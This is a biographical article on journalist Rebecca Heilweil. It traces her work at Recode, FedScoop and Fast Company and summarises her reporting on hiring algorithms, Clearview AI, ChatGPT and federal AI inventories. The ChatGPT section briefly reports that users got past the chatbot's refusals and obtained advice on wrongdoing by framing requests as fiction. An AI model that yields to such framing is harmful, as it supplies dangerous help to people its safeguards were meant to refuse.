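# Rebecca Heilweil: technology reporter at Recode, FedScoop and Fast Company

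## Her career, post by post

Rebecca Heilweil is an American journalist who writes about artificial intelligence, technology policy and the space industry. She joined Recode, the technology site of the news publication Vox, in December 2019, and moved in 2023 to FedScoop, a trade publication about technology in the US government. Since autumn 2025 she has been a senior writer at Fast Company, a business magazine. She is also writing a history of the International Space Station. Most of the firm dates come from hiring notices in the trade press, because her author notes are undated.

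Heilweil graduated from the University of Pennsylvania, according to Roush (2023), *FedScoop hires Heilweil as tech reporter*, a short notice on Talking Biz News, which follows the careers of business journalists. The year of her graduation is not public. By the time she was at Recode, she had written for Wired, Fortune, the Wall Street Journal and the Philadelphia Inquirer, according to WPR's *Rebecca Heilweil*, a biography from that period on Wisconsin Public Radio's website. Later biographies add Slate, IEEE Spectrum, MIT Technology Review and New York Focus. None of these biographies dates the work or separates freelance articles from staff jobs, so the order of her work before Recode is unclear.

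### Recode and Open Sourced

Recode was nearly six years old when Heilweil arrived. Kara Swisher and Walt Mossberg, two former Wall Street Journal technology journalists who had run the site All Things D, started it in January 2014, and Vox acquired it in May 2015 (Roush, 2023, *Vox is retiring the Recode brand*). It stayed a separate website inside Vox Media, the holding company that also owned Vox.com, The Verge and several others. Axios' *Recode is moving to Vox.com* (2018) reported the plan to stop running Recode as a separate site and publish its articles on Vox.com, still under the Recode name.

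The change took effect in May 2019. Samantha Oltman, previously deputy technology and business editor at BuzzFeed News, became Recode's editor, while Swisher stayed on as editor-at-large and podcast host. A company spokesperson told The Drum (2019), a marketing trade magazine, that the technology stories readers cared about were very different from those of 2015. The spokesperson argued that the biggest technology companies now affected everyone's daily life and that "technology isn't a silo". The change meant that a new reporter would be writing for Vox's general audience, most of whom did not work in technology. She would often write explainers, the articles Vox was known for, which set out how something works and why it matters, usually without breaking news.

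On 10 December 2019, Nieman Lab, Harvard's publication about the future of journalism, reported that Heilweil was joining Recode to cover AI and algorithms for Open Sourced, a series of articles and videos about the hidden workings of everyday technology. The article, *As it settles into Vox, Recode is starting a new project*, is the earliest dated evidence of her at Recode; her exact first day is not public. The Omidyar Network, the philanthropic investment firm of eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar, was funding the project for one year, on terms Vox would not disclose.

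Sara Morrison, the other new reporter on the small team, covered personal data and privacy. Joss Fong and Cleo Abram, who had worked on Vox's Netflix and YouTube shows, made the videos, and Lauren Katz, a senior engagement manager, ran the project's work with readers. Oltman told Nieman Lab that the aim was "cutting through the apathy that a lot of people have about tech". She thought people were apathetic because technology seemed mysterious to them, and that learning what choices they had would give them some power back.

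Vox (2019) made this case more fully in its launch announcement the same day. It argued that few people understand AI or digital privacy, so both attract hype and fear. It said some readers reject new technology outright, others blame a few large companies for society's failings, and others resign themselves to losing their privacy. Readers who knew the risks and benefits, it argued, could make informed choices and ask more of technology companies and the politicians who regulate them. The editors therefore committed to avoiding both enthusiasm and alarm, though the word "hidden" in the project's subtitle, *The hidden consequences of tech*, sounds closer to alarm.

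In the announcement, Vox also promised to put its own privacy policy into plain English, explain cookies (the small files that websites use to track visitors), and look at how political advertisers might target individual voters in the 2020 election. Heilweil's side of the project included facial recognition (software that turns a face in an image into numbers and compares them with those of other faces) and the use of AI to filter job applications. The editors wanted to know whether such filtering "helps level the playing field or raises new barriers". That question concerns algorithmic bias, meaning systematic unfairness in a computer system's outputs, often learned from records of past human decisions. For example, a program trained on a company's past hiring could go on favouring whichever group the company had favoured. Heilweil later covered both of the subjects listed at the launch,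 writing about hiring software and the face-search company Clearview AI.

Outside funding raises the worry that a funder will influence a newsroom's coverage. Vox said that its own journalists produced all Open Sourced content and that the content was editorially independent. The company did not disclose the terms of the grant, so readers had to take this on trust.

Open Sourced differed from an ordinary series by using readers as a source of evidence. Recommendation and advertising systems show each person something different, so a reporter who looks at her own screen learns only how the system treats her. Gather's *How Vox Used a Reporting Network to Investigate Data, Privacy, Algorithms*, a case study from a University of Oregon project on journalism and its communities, describes how the network addressed this problem. Readers signed up through a Google Form at the bottom of an article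 about the network. Katz emailed them on a fixed schedule so that nobody would volunteer and then hear nothing. When a reporter needed material, the team sent out a request, for instance for screenshots of advertisements that readers believed were aimed at them, and the reporter could compare the responses. Katz also interviewed Vox's director of information security and published an account of where participants' answers would go, because a project about opaque data collection needed to be clear about its own.

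By the time of the case study, the network had more than 2,000 members, and the team had sent out five such requests, each of which drew dozens and sometimes hundreds of responses. Those numbers are respectable for gathering examples but a much weaker basis for claims about how a technology affects the population at large, because the members were volunteers from Vox's own audience. Nieman Lab had raised this at the launch, noting that technology affects people differently by race, gender and income. Blair Hickman, Vox's director of audience, replied that the team would first see who signed up and was exploring partnerships with publications and online communities that had more diverse members. Katz told Gather that the reporters should have been trained earlier in how to use the network. The team also planned surveys to find out whether readers understood the issues better afterwards, but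 Gather's account includes only the membership figure and no survey results.

Heilweil's work at Recode went beyond the project's original limits. According to the WPR biography, she covered "artificial intelligence, algorithms, and automation". In a May 2023 notice, Roush highlighted her coverage of NASA's social media policy for astronauts and the Biden administration's policy on electric vehicles. Both subjects concern the federal government and fit the job she took next.

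Vox retired the Recode name on 6 March 2023. Nieman Lab's *What We’re Reading* (2023) quoted the company's message to readers, which promised that the same reporters would continue under the heading of Vox's technology section. Eleven weeks later, Heilweil had a new employer. Neither her reason for leaving Vox nor the date she left is public, so any link between the end of the brand and her departure is a guess.

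### FedScoop

Roush announced on 22 May 2023 that Heilweil had joined FedScoop as a technology reporter. She was to cover information technology and technology policy at federal agencies, including NASA and the Department of Transportation. The wording ("has joined") suggests that she had already started, but doesn't show on which day. Her first article for the site was presumably the one about a new Homeland Security policy on body-worn cameras, which is the only article on the last page of her FedScoop archive.

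FedScoop is a trade publication, written for people with a professional stake in its subject. ProPublica, the investigative newsroom, used the same term for FedScoop's sister site CyberScoop, calling it "a trade publication focused on government technology news". FedScoop's natural readers are the officials who buy and run computer systems for federal agencies, and the companies that sell to them. Her stories for these readers covered a federal employee survey, a backlog of applications from retiring civil servants, the rules for security contracts and a strategy for mapping data at USAID, the foreign aid agency. Few general newspapers would have printed these as separate stories, but a reporter who covers such subjects every week learns which documents agencies must publish and notices when one of them changes.

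Neither Roush's notice nor an early author note on CyberScoop mentions AI as part of her job; the note lists her subjects as space, transportation, quantum computing and disaster management. Yet FedScoop's archive shows that she soon covered Homeland Security's use of software to compare faces and Meta's rules for AI-generated political advertisements, and interviewed the president of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, about a presidential order on AI. Another headline concerns the Department of Veterans Affairs, which was considering several trials of generative AI, models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok that produce text, images or code on request. The timing probably explains a good part of the shift. She arrived six months after the release of ChatGPT, when federal agencies were deciding whether their staff could use such tools, and a reporter on government technology would have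 had trouble avoiding the subject.

Her descriptions of herself changed in the same way. SXSW's *Rebecca Heilweil*, a speaker's biography for the 2024 festival in Austin, Texas, gives her field as "emerging technology policy" and her title as "Tech Reporter". The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Rebecca Heilweil*, an undated page, lists artificial intelligence and privacy among her topics at FedScoop. The foundation, which is close to the German Green party, had made her a Transatlantic Media Fellow. She was to report from Europe on algorithmic accountability, meaning how institutions can be held responsible for what their automated systems do, and to look for lessons for American policymakers.

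The last version of her author note, FedScoop's *Rebecca Heilweil*, says she "was an investigative reporter" who wrote about "the intersection of government, tech policy, and emerging technologies". It no longer calls her a technology reporter, but the date of that change is not public. Her SXSW biography suggests the change probably came after early 2024, though speakers' biographies are often out of date. The note's past tense shows only that FedScoop edited it after she left. It is also unclear whether the new title marked a promotion with different duties. The title does fit her work in the archive, which includes an article marked "Exclusive" reporting that a Russian breach of Microsoft had affected the federal government, and another on the immigration agency ICE's efforts to get privacy approvals connected with phone location data.

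Heilweil left FedScoop in September 2025, after about two years and four months. In a hiring notice, Roush summarized her time there by listing stories she had broken, about the government's interest in Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI; Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the Russian hacking group behind the breach; and the Department of Homeland Security. Hiring notices are friendly, so the list isn't an independent judgement of her work, but its emphasis on breaking news is very different from the explainers of Open Sourced. At FedScoop she also reported repeatedly on the AI use case inventories, the public lists of AI applications that most federal agencies must publish each year.

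### Fast Company and the space station book

Heilweil joined Fast Company after FedScoop, although several biographies still online, including those from SXSW and the Heinrich Böll Foundation, list FedScoop as her current employer. *Fast Company hires Heilweil as senior writer* (Roush, 2025), dated 29 September 2025, reports that she left FedScoop that month and would start at Fast Company later that week. Her brief there is the technology industry broadly, including artificial intelligence, technology policy and the commercial space industry.

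Fast Company covers innovation in technology, leadership, creativity and design. Its promotional description, reproduced in Thayer Leadership's *Fast Company*, says its articles are "written for and about the most progressive business leaders". At FedScoop, Heilweil usually covered technology companies as suppliers to government agencies, whereas at Fast Company the company itself is the natural subject and the government may be only the source of records. *We obtained nearly 1,000 complaints about SpaceX’s Starlink. Here’s what they reveal* (29 April 2026) shows how her habits from FedScoop carried over. It examines a private satellite internet service through complaints to the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecommunications regulator, which released them in response to a public records request. In 2026 she also published opinion pieces on AI in the magazine.

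Heilweil covered space for years before Fast Company made it part of her brief, with an article on astronauts' social media at Recode and the NASA beat at FedScoop. Her first announced book is a history of the International Space Station. Roush mentioned in September 2025 that Heilweil was working on it and that Astra House would publish it in 2027, though the month is not yet public. The Sloan Foundation's grant record, *Rebecca Heilweil* (2026), gives the title as *How to Kill a Space Station*. The foundation awarded her $27,000 in 2026 for research and writing, under the books section of its programme for the public understanding of science.

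## Recode: explaining algorithms, face searches and platforms

### Hiring software

One of Heilweil's first articles for Recode, *Artificial Intelligence Will Help Determine If You Get Your Next Job* (2019), was about the software that companies use to recruit staff. She wrote that robots were not yet making job offers, but that recruiters were increasingly using AI to make the first round of cuts, and even to determine who saw a job advertisement. Bias in who sees an advertisement is especially hard to notice, because people who never see it don't know they missed it. She cited a LinkedIn survey from the previous year in which 67 percent of hiring managers and recruiters said AI was saving them time. The figure mostly helps to explain why companies wanted the software, since LinkedIn sells recruiting tools and saving time is different from choosing well.

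Early in 2020 she wrote a general explainer on algorithmic bias for Open Sourced, which again discussed hiring. She began by acknowledging that people are biased and make mistakes, but said this didn't make algorithms any better. She explained how a computer learns from data using the example of recognizing books. Engineers give the computer the texture, weight and dimensions of many objects and tell it which ones are books. It finds the patterns that separate books from everything else, then applies them to new objects. The engineers know which objects are books, but when a computer learns from records of job applicants, the closest thing to a correct answer is often the company's past decision.

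Deleting the column that records sex from a hiring program's data does little good when other columns carry much of the same information. Suppose a company has 1,000 old applications, 900 from men and 100 from women, and it hired 90 of the men and two of the women. Twenty of the women went to women's colleges, and the company hired none of them, against about 9 percent of applicants overall. An engineer who wants a fair program deletes the column for sex and has the program predict from the remaining data whom the company hired. The program will probably count a women's college against an applicant, even though the data no longer records which applicants were women. Home addresses and first names can stand in for race in the same way.

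Heilweil's real example of how this bias arises was a résumé-screening tool that Amazon had tried to build, which Reuters first reported. Amazon developed the tool using résumés it had collected over a decade, mostly from men. The tool learned to discriminate against women, in part by using attendance at a women's college as a proxy for gender. Amazon said that it never used the tool and that the tool did not work, for several reasons.

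OnLabor, a blog about labour law, describes a résumé-screening tool that identified being named Jared and having played lacrosse as the two best predictors of success at work. Neither has much to do with doing a job well, but both are more common among affluent white Americans. Companies still market such software as a remedy for human bias.

Companies that use AI often answer that they choose representative data and audit their systems regularly. Lily Hu, then a doctoral candidate at Harvard who studied fairness in AI, told Recode that fair results on an old dataset don't guarantee fair results on later ones. An audit measures how a program treats people whose data the company already has, but next year's applicants may come from different schools or describe their work in different words. Hu's objection is strong against a company that offers a single audit as proof of fairness. Repeated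 audits would partly address it, but they would reveal a new problem only after the program had turned some people away.

Audits can also miss existing bias. Nicol Turner-Lee of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Heilweil that bias can lie in a system's accuracy, when it makes more mistakes about one group than another, or in its impact, when its decisions differ greatly between groups. A company that checks only error rates could miss a large gap in hiring between groups. Heilweil added that a tool might be fairly accurate for white women but not for black women. A tool that is right for 95 percent of white women and 75 percent of black women would be 90 percent accurate for women overall if three quarters of the women tested were white.

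Hu also made a more basic objection, which better data would not resolve. Courts use software to predict whether a prisoner will reoffend, but even a perfect prediction would not settle whether that person deserves parole. That depends on what a criminal justice system is for, a question to which Hu saw no objective answer. Heilweil concluded from this that some algorithms probably shouldn't exist.

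Recode's editors had hoped that Open Sourced would make readers feel they had choices, but Heilweil wrote in the explainer that individuals probably could not solve algorithmic bias, because people rarely learn how a system treated anyone else. She mentioned a married couple who had applied for the Apple Card and received very different credit limits, which Turner-Lee considered a rare chance to compare results. Heilweil wanted companies to disclose more, and she ended by urging readers to push the government to rein in the technology. Some of this would not have needed new laws, since the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces laws against workplace discrimination, was reportedly already looking into at least two cases involving algorithms.

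*HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (Kahn, 2021) reported that HireVue, which sells software for video interviews, stopped monitoring applicants' faces in January 2021. The article also mentions the best case for such software, the journalist Malcolm Gladwell's theory that people are very bad at predicting who will do a job well. Some newer evidence also supports the software. In one field experiment, an AI tool scored women and under-represented minorities higher than human evaluators did, and it predicted applicants' later success in finding work substantially better than human recruiters did.

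Other evidence supports Heilweil's worries. The Walrus' *Companies Are Outsourcing Job Interviews to AI. What Could Go Wrong?* reports that the makers of these tools now face lawsuits. It quotes Hilke Schellmann, who wrote a book on AI in the workplace and warns that one faulty résumé-reading tool could discriminate against hundreds of thousands of people. In *Q&A*, an article for Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, Smith (2026) describes a study by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues. They found that when many employers buy from the same few vendors, the same applicants can be rejected repeatedly, with "clear racial disparities".

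If an applicant has an even chance at each of ten employers and they judge independently, the chance that all ten reject the applicant is about one in a thousand. If all ten rely on one program that gives them the same answer, the chance is one in two. Heilweil wrote mainly about bias within a single system, and the Stanford study adds that the harm depends on how many employers use the same one.

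### Clearview AI

Clearview AI sells a search engine for faces. The public learned of it in January 2020 from Kashmir Hill's New York Times article *The Secretive Company That Might End Privacy as We Know It*, which described how the company began, how its software worked and how police came to use it. Part of the evidence came from public records requests by MuckRock, a website that helps people file them. Emails from the police department in Clifton, New Jersey, showed that officers liked Clearview partly because they could search for people in the field without telling them. The company told the Times that more than 600 law enforcement agencies were using its product and that it found a match up to 75 percent of the time, a figure that doesn't measure how many of the matches were correct.

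About three weeks later, on 11 February, Heilweil (2020) published *The world’s scariest facial recognition company, explained*, an explainer for a general audience on what the company did with people's photographs. Heilweil credited the Times investigation near the top. Vox seems to have updated the article afterwards, because it refers to what the Times "reported in February".

Clearview uses a program to copy pictures from websites in bulk, which is called scraping. The company said it had more than 3 billion images from across the internet, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. Its facial recognition software represents each face as numbers so that it can compare them. When a user uploads a picture of a stranger, the software returns the images whose numbers are closest, with links to the websites where Clearview found them. Those websites often show a name, an employer or friends.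 Older police systems could require a subject to look straight ahead, as in a mug shot, but according to the Times, Clearview's software worked with faces from many angles.

The size of the collection makes the search powerful, but it also creates more chances for error. If the software wrongly matched two strangers only once in a million comparisons, a hypothetical rate, a search through 3 billion images would still turn up about 3,000 wrong matches. As in any search of this kind, a stricter standard for a match would reduce that number but miss more pictures of the right person. Heilweil noted that facial recognition in general had proved less accurate for women and people of colour, though that evidence was not from a test of Clearview's product.

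Hoan Ton-That, then Clearview's chief executive, told Recode by email that Clearview was "a search engine for publicly available images". He said it did not and could not index private images, such as photos in a private Instagram account. A picture that had once been public might be searchable, depending on when it was public.

As Heilweil pointed out, Clearview could also find pictures that other people had posted, even without the subject's knowledge or consent, so keeping one's own account private was only a partial defence. Ton-That's last point also meant that deleting or hiding a picture later might not remove it from Clearview's database. The comparison with a search engine is also incomplete, because ordinary search engines mostly need a name to find a person, while Clearview's needs only a face, which a passer-by can photograph.

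Heilweil openly criticized Clearview, calling it a "shady startup" and its technology a frightening step towards an all-powerful system. She wrote that the company had consistently misrepresented the extent of its work and its ambitions. Her tone was noticeably less calm than the one Vox had promised for Open Sourced two months before. She also reported Clearview's argument that it helped to catch dangerous people, and the Times' finding that it had helped to identify child victims in abuse videos. She explained that residents of California and the European Union could ask Clearview for its data on them, though they would probably have to send the company a copy of an official photo ID first.

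Clearview initially said that its tool was only for law enforcement and a few private companies. Hill, who later wrote a book about Clearview, was still worried about private use when she spoke to Apple News. She discussed a business that had used facial recognition to keep out its enemies, and feared "a new era of discrimination" if others copied it.

Clearview is still in business and fighting regulators in late 2026. Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reports that it is contesting a fine from the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator. The company argues that its technology does not monitor people's behaviour, since British data protection law can apply to foreign companies that do. It says that an order to delete its data could end its business. Its product may soon go further than the one Heilweil described.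 Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition*, describes an AI tool that could follow a face search with automated research into a person's online identity, background and associates. In 2020 users had to open the links and piece that together themselves.

### ChatGPT and the first rules for it

*AI Is Finally Good at Stuff, and That's a Problem* (Heilweil, 2022) explained to Vox's readers why they kept hearing about ChatGPT, which was then a week old. The article is dated 7 December 2022, and Portside, a left-wing news digest, republished it. By then, Heilweil's author note listed her subjects as emerging technology, artificial intelligence and the supply chain. She could test ChatGPT herself, which she could hardly have done with an employer's private screening software. She had it make jokes, write television episodes, compose music and debug computer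 code, and she interviewed academics about what it meant for their work.

She argued that because AI was starting to rival people at some tasks, society had to decide which tasks it wanted people to keep doing. Her examples came mostly from education. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, had told his students to have GPT, the model behind the chatbot, write an essay on a topic from his course. The results were reasonable, though not good enough for an A, and passed a check by the anti-plagiarism software Turnitin. Such software mainly looked for text that matched existing sources, which a newly generated essay may not do. Turnitin did not answer Heilweil's repeated requests for comment.

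Heilweil attributed both ChatGPT's good writing and its mistakes to the way a language model works. The model uses patterns from an enormous amount of text to predict which word is likely to come next, adds a word, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Heilweil compared the process to Google's suggestions to people writing emails. OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT on examples of human conversation, which made its replies sound more natural. ChatGPT works best on subjects that many people have written about, such as a Shakespeare play. But a likely sentence can still be false, so she called ChatGPT "an even more confident bullshitter" than it was a writer.

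Her evidence for ChatGPT's abilities was thin, which was probably inevitable after a week. One Twitter user reported that it had scored around the 52nd percentile on a mock SAT, the American college entrance exam, barely better than the average student. Kris Jordan, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, said it had earned a perfect mark on his final exam, far above his students' median. Two informal trials could show that the software was sometimes very good, but not how often. The scores are now only of historical interest, because the models of 2026 do far harder work than a university exam.

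Websites and AI companies were already making rules about what the software could write and where people could post it. OpenAI had designed ChatGPT to refuse some requests, but Heilweil reported that users could easily get advice on wrongdoing by telling the chatbot it was writing fiction. Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, had banned ChatGPT's answers because they were very likely to be wrong. The ban makes sense given what she wrote about confident mistakes, because a user could produce a plausible answer in seconds, while finding the error might take someone else much longer.

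Heilweil ended the article by quoting Phillip Dawson, an expert on exam cheating at Deakin University in Australia. A teacher had warned Dawson not to rely on a calculator, since he would not always have one in his pocket. "We all know how that turned out", he told Recode. The comparison suggests that schools would be foolish to expect students to do without AI. It works less well for ChatGPT because, unlike a calculator, ChatGPT can make up answers, as Heilweil had just described.

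## FedScoop: how the US government uses AI

### The AI use case inventories

Much of Heilweil's AI reporting at FedScoop began with lists of AI uses that federal agencies had to publish. In December 2020, during the last weeks of Donald Trump's first term, the White House issued Executive Order 13960, which required each agency to inventory its current and planned uses of AI, make sure they were consistent with the order's principles, and share the inventory with other agencies. Every year, each agency also had to publish a version without the classified and sensitive entries. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies were exempt. A council of chief information officers wrote the detailed instructions. It was led by officials of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies carry out such orders. Agencies began putting their inventories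 online in June 2022, and Congress wrote the requirement into law that year.

One of Heilweil's early stories was about a single line in the Transportation Department's inventory. The department had listed air traffic staff at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as having used ChatGPT for less than a year to help write code. FedScoop's *FAA says it does not use ChatGPT in any systems* reported that the FAA told the publication in late July 2023 that the entry was an error and that it did not use ChatGPT in any of its systems. The department deleted the line after FedScoop asked about it. The FAA's explanation is weak, because whoever filled in the form also recorded how long the tool had been in use. An employee might have used the chatbot without approval, or listed an idea as if it were already in operation. By October 2024, the FAA was planning research on language models for safety-critical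 software, according to a later FedScoop article.

Heilweil and her colleague Madison Alder then looked for such problems across the government. FedScoop credited both with the series in *Government's adoption of AI*, its entry for the Azbee Awards, a trade journalism prize. For *The government is struggling to track its AI. And that's a problem*, published in August 2023, FedScoop compared the inventories of the more than 20 large agencies that the order covered with the agencies' other public statements.

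The clearest gap was at the Transportation Security Administration, which screens airport passengers. Its inventory had one entry, an algorithm for assessing the risk of covid-19 at airports, and left out its facial recognition program, perhaps its most controversial use of AI. The Department of Housing and Urban Development reported no AI, although a February 2020 report to another federal body had identified a prototype chatbot there. The Small Business Administration also reported none, but in the same month as its inventory it had announced that it was using AI to vet loan applications. A spokesperson said the first phase of its search had covered only AI that made the agency's own operations more efficient.

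The housing example is weaker than the airport one. A prototype from 2020 might no longer have existed in 2023, and the instructions excluded research and development. The Environmental Protection Agency said it left several projects described in a 2022 presentation out of its inventory because they were still in development. But the inventories had to include planned uses, and it was unclear how to distinguish these from research. Agencies also used different search methods. Some asked every office to report its AI, while the Labor Department found most of its examples through its own AI centre. Confusion therefore probably explains more of the gaps than concealment does, though the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees the airport agency, did not answer FedScoop's request for comment.

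This method could reveal only uses that an agency had mentioned elsewhere, so there may have been more omissions. In October 2023, FedScoop's *Policy experts see missing pieces in agencies' AI use case disclosures* reported that the government site AI.gov listed only 27 agencies with inventories, while Stanford researchers estimated that the order covered more than 70. Some of the missing agencies may have had no AI, but OMB had said that they still had to post a statement that they had none.

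By then the White House had combined more than 700 uses of AI in one spreadsheet. This made them easier to compare, but the spreadsheet left out vendors' names. Ben Winters of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a digital rights group, wanted the names included so the public could use the list to check how agencies spent their money.

### What the reporting changed

The best evidence that the reporting had an effect comes from the National Archives. The agency had posted its inventory only on an internal website for federal employees and described it as "not open to the public". When FedScoop asked OMB about this, OMB said agencies had to post a public version on their own websites. The Archives then agreed to publish its inventory, as Heilweil reported in *National Archives will make its AI use case inventory public*.

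Later that month, Alder and Heilweil (2023) described the agency's AI inventory in *National Archives discloses planned AI uses for record management*. The agency wanted to use AI to fill in the descriptive information attached to its documents and to help answer public records requests. The *Inventory of NARA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Cases* is still public and now includes Google's Gemini.

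OMB's response to the wider criticism was milder. In Heilweil's next article, *OMB acknowledges issues with process for inventorying AI use cases*, a spokesperson said officials were working with agencies to "address issues with reporting" and pointed out that small agencies had to take part for the first time that year. In its prize entry, which won a regional silver award, FedScoop claimed that its persistence had led the White House to offer an exclusive interview about how it would improve the inventories. FedScoop had an obvious reason to describe its influence generously in a prize entry. The White House also had its own reasons to want better lists, since it was preparing a new executive order on AI at the time.

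Others had noticed the problem before FedScoop. In December 2022, Stanford researchers warned that as many as half of federal departments had yet to provide a complete inventory. Stanford's Daniel Ho and colleagues had checked, action by action, how far the government had carried out this order, an earlier order on AI and a related law. EPIC had also raised concerns about compliance, and FedScoop credited both groups in its August investigation. FedScoop's reporters went further by asking the responsible agencies about particular omissions, some of which the agencies then explained or corrected.

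Even if every agency had published its list, the lists could still have left out some uses of AI. John Davisson, a lawyer at EPIC, told FedScoop that agencies decide for themselves which uses to withhold. He said the public can't easily challenge those decisions, unlike decisions made under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets anyone request government records.

In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, its own review of 23 large civilian agencies. Twenty of them had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI for the 2022 fiscal year, but only five had given comprehensive information about each one. Two agencies' inventories included uses that the agencies later decided were not AI. The auditors made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies and told 15 agencies to update their inventories.

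The audit supports FedScoop's findings, particularly because the auditors used a different method. They checked the entries against the official instructions, whereas FedScoop looked for missing entries. The audit is poor evidence of FedScoop's influence, since it covered inventories from the 2022 fiscal year and had probably begun before the August investigation. Corrections came slowly. When Homeland Security sent the auditors its 2023 inventory in March 2024, they found it still had gaps.

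The inventories have since grown several times over. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) says OMB's list for 2025 contains 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, up 105 percent from 1,757 the year before. The 1,757 figure was apparently an early count. Alder's history of the inventories, FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way*, gives a final 2024 total of 2,133, which makes the rise 69 percent. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) also reports 69 percent, but from 41 agencies. The other 15 may have told OMB they had no uses to list.

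Some of this growth probably reflects clearer instructions rather than more AI. The total also omits much everyday use, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report ordinary commercial products together instead of listing each use. But agencies had already retired roughly 9 percent of the listed uses, according to FedScoop.

The most serious gap is now in information about risk. Agencies must give extra details about "high-impact" uses, in which AI is the main basis for an important outcome. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required details about safeguards, such as testing, monitoring and ways to appeal. The public often could not learn that a system existed in 2023, and even when it knows about one now, it may not know whether anyone tested it.

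### Chatbots and federal records

While Heilweil and Alder were checking the inventories, agencies were deciding what to do about generative AI. The State Department built its own chatbot, StateChat. Kelly Fletcher, the department's chief information officer, said in FedScoop's *State Department is launching an internal chatbot* that employees were asking for such a tool to help with work such as translation, now that the public could use ChatGPT. Reuters' *US State Department cable says agency using AI* (2025) later reported that StateChat would also help with a more sensitive task, choosing the members of the panels that decide on diplomats' promotions.

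In April 2024, Heilweil explored whether the public could see what federal staff asked chatbots and what the chatbots answered, in FedScoop's *Generative AI could raise questions for federal records laws*. She started with an amendment to OpenAI's terms of service that the Department of Homeland Security had posted on its website. The department had provisionally approved several generative AI products, including ChatGPT and Claude 2. Under the amendment, material from the department and its users could count as federal records, and the department, not OpenAI, was responsible for managing them.

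Heilweil asked specialists in records law about the clause. Enid Zhou of EPIC said it did not make clear whether the law covered only the chatbot's answers or also the questions that officials typed in. She was also unsure whether an agency could search a company's systems for records that someone had requested. She expected some agencies to withhold AI material under an exemption for internal deliberations. Beryl Lipton of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, another digital rights group, argued that the answers should be open to requests, and that agencies should record when they used AI to search for documents.

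The National Archives addressed part of this in August 2026 in its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. According to FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*, agencies must keep AI material when they rely on it for a decision or use it for official business. They must also keep prompts (the instructions users type in) if employees circulate them or use them for official purposes. Employees may discard unused answers and private meeting notes.

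That settles Zhou's first point fairly clearly, though each agency still decides which of its material qualifies. The spread of AI is a likelier reason for the guidance than Heilweil's article, which came out more than two years earlier. By May 2026, more than 3.4 million people across the government were using AI through deals arranged by the General Services Administration, which buys goods and software for the government.

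### Phone locations and face searches

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used to buy location data that companies had collected from people's phones. Adam Schwartz of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said ICE would need a warrant to get the same data directly from a phone company, and argued that buying it without one should be unconstitutional. The courts had not yet ruled on this.

In September 2023, Homeland Security's inspector general found that ICE had broken privacy rules by using commercial telemetry data without an approved privacy impact assessment, a document that explains how a system might use people's personal information. ICE had made more than 16,000 searches in two databases in fiscal years 2019 and 2020. An employee of the border agency had used location data to track coworkers. ICE at first said it would continue using the data, but FedScoop's *ICE says it's stopped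 using commercial telemetry data* reported in January 2024 that it had stopped.

Heilweil returned to the subject later that year in FedScoop's *ICE pursuing privacy approvals related to controversial phone location data*. ICE said it had received no new requests to use the data since December 2022, but it had submitted a draft privacy assessment for approval and planned to write procedures for using the data. ICE did not answer FedScoop's questions about the draft, so it was unclear whether the agency was completing overdue paperwork or preparing to resume using the data. Julie Mao of Just Futures Law, an immigrant rights group, thought ICE was saying one thing and doing another.

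Later events support Mao's suspicion. Marcus reports in *ICE just bought new tool to monitor hundreds of millions of smartphones* that ICE sought access to tools that track people's locations using data from hundreds of millions of phones. Biometric Update's *ICE seeks industry input on ad tech location data for investigative use* describes the agency's request to companies for information about advertising data that could help investigators.

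In September 2025, Heilweil wrote again about Clearview AI, which she had covered at Recode. FedScoop's *Clearview AI is building a deepfake detection tool* reported that the company was working on software to identify faces created or altered by AI. Its customers by then included ICE and the FBI. According to FedScoop's *Clearview AI*, an Interior Department unit that investigates missing and murdered people is also set to use Clearview's tools to find victims and suspects.

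Fake faces are a particular problem for a company that collects photographs from the internet. Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, told Heilweil that a facial recognition system may treat a fake face as a real person, creating "ghost identities" in the database. Systems trained on fake faces can also become less accurate for real people, or inherit biases from the software that made the images.

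Heilweil's source for the detector was Hal Lambert, Clearview's co-chief executive. He hoped to have it ready by the end of the year but gave few details. He said deepfakes had not yet been a major problem for the company.

Lambert also dismissed fears of a surveillance state, saying that the police could not connect the tool to a live camera feed and that its images were public. Neither point addresses the older worry that a single photograph can be enough to identify a stranger. Heilweil did not make that argument herself, but she reported that civil liberties groups had longstanding concerns and that some lawmakers had asked agencies to stop using the tool. The article was much more restrained than her 2020 article about Clearview.

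### Midnight Blizzard and Grok

Some of her stories depended on information that the government had not published. In April 2024 FedScoop and its sister site, CyberScoop, reported that the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, had issued an emergency directive about Midnight Blizzard's theft of emails from Microsoft. Three officials confirmed the directive, and the newsroom saw a summary of it. Alder contributed to the CyberScoop article, *Federal government affected by Russian breach of Microsoft*. CISA (2024) published the directive about a week later. It required agencies to analyse the stolen emails and reset any compromised passwords and other credentials.

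FedScoop's July 2025 story about Grok began with a public page on GitHub, a website where programmers share and discuss code. The page, apparently run by GSA, had a section called "Introduce Grok 3", where several people discussed the model and one seemed to be having trouble getting access to test it. FedScoop matched several of their names to GSA staff. Two people familiar with the matter said that GSA had approved Grok for its internal chatbot, GSAi.

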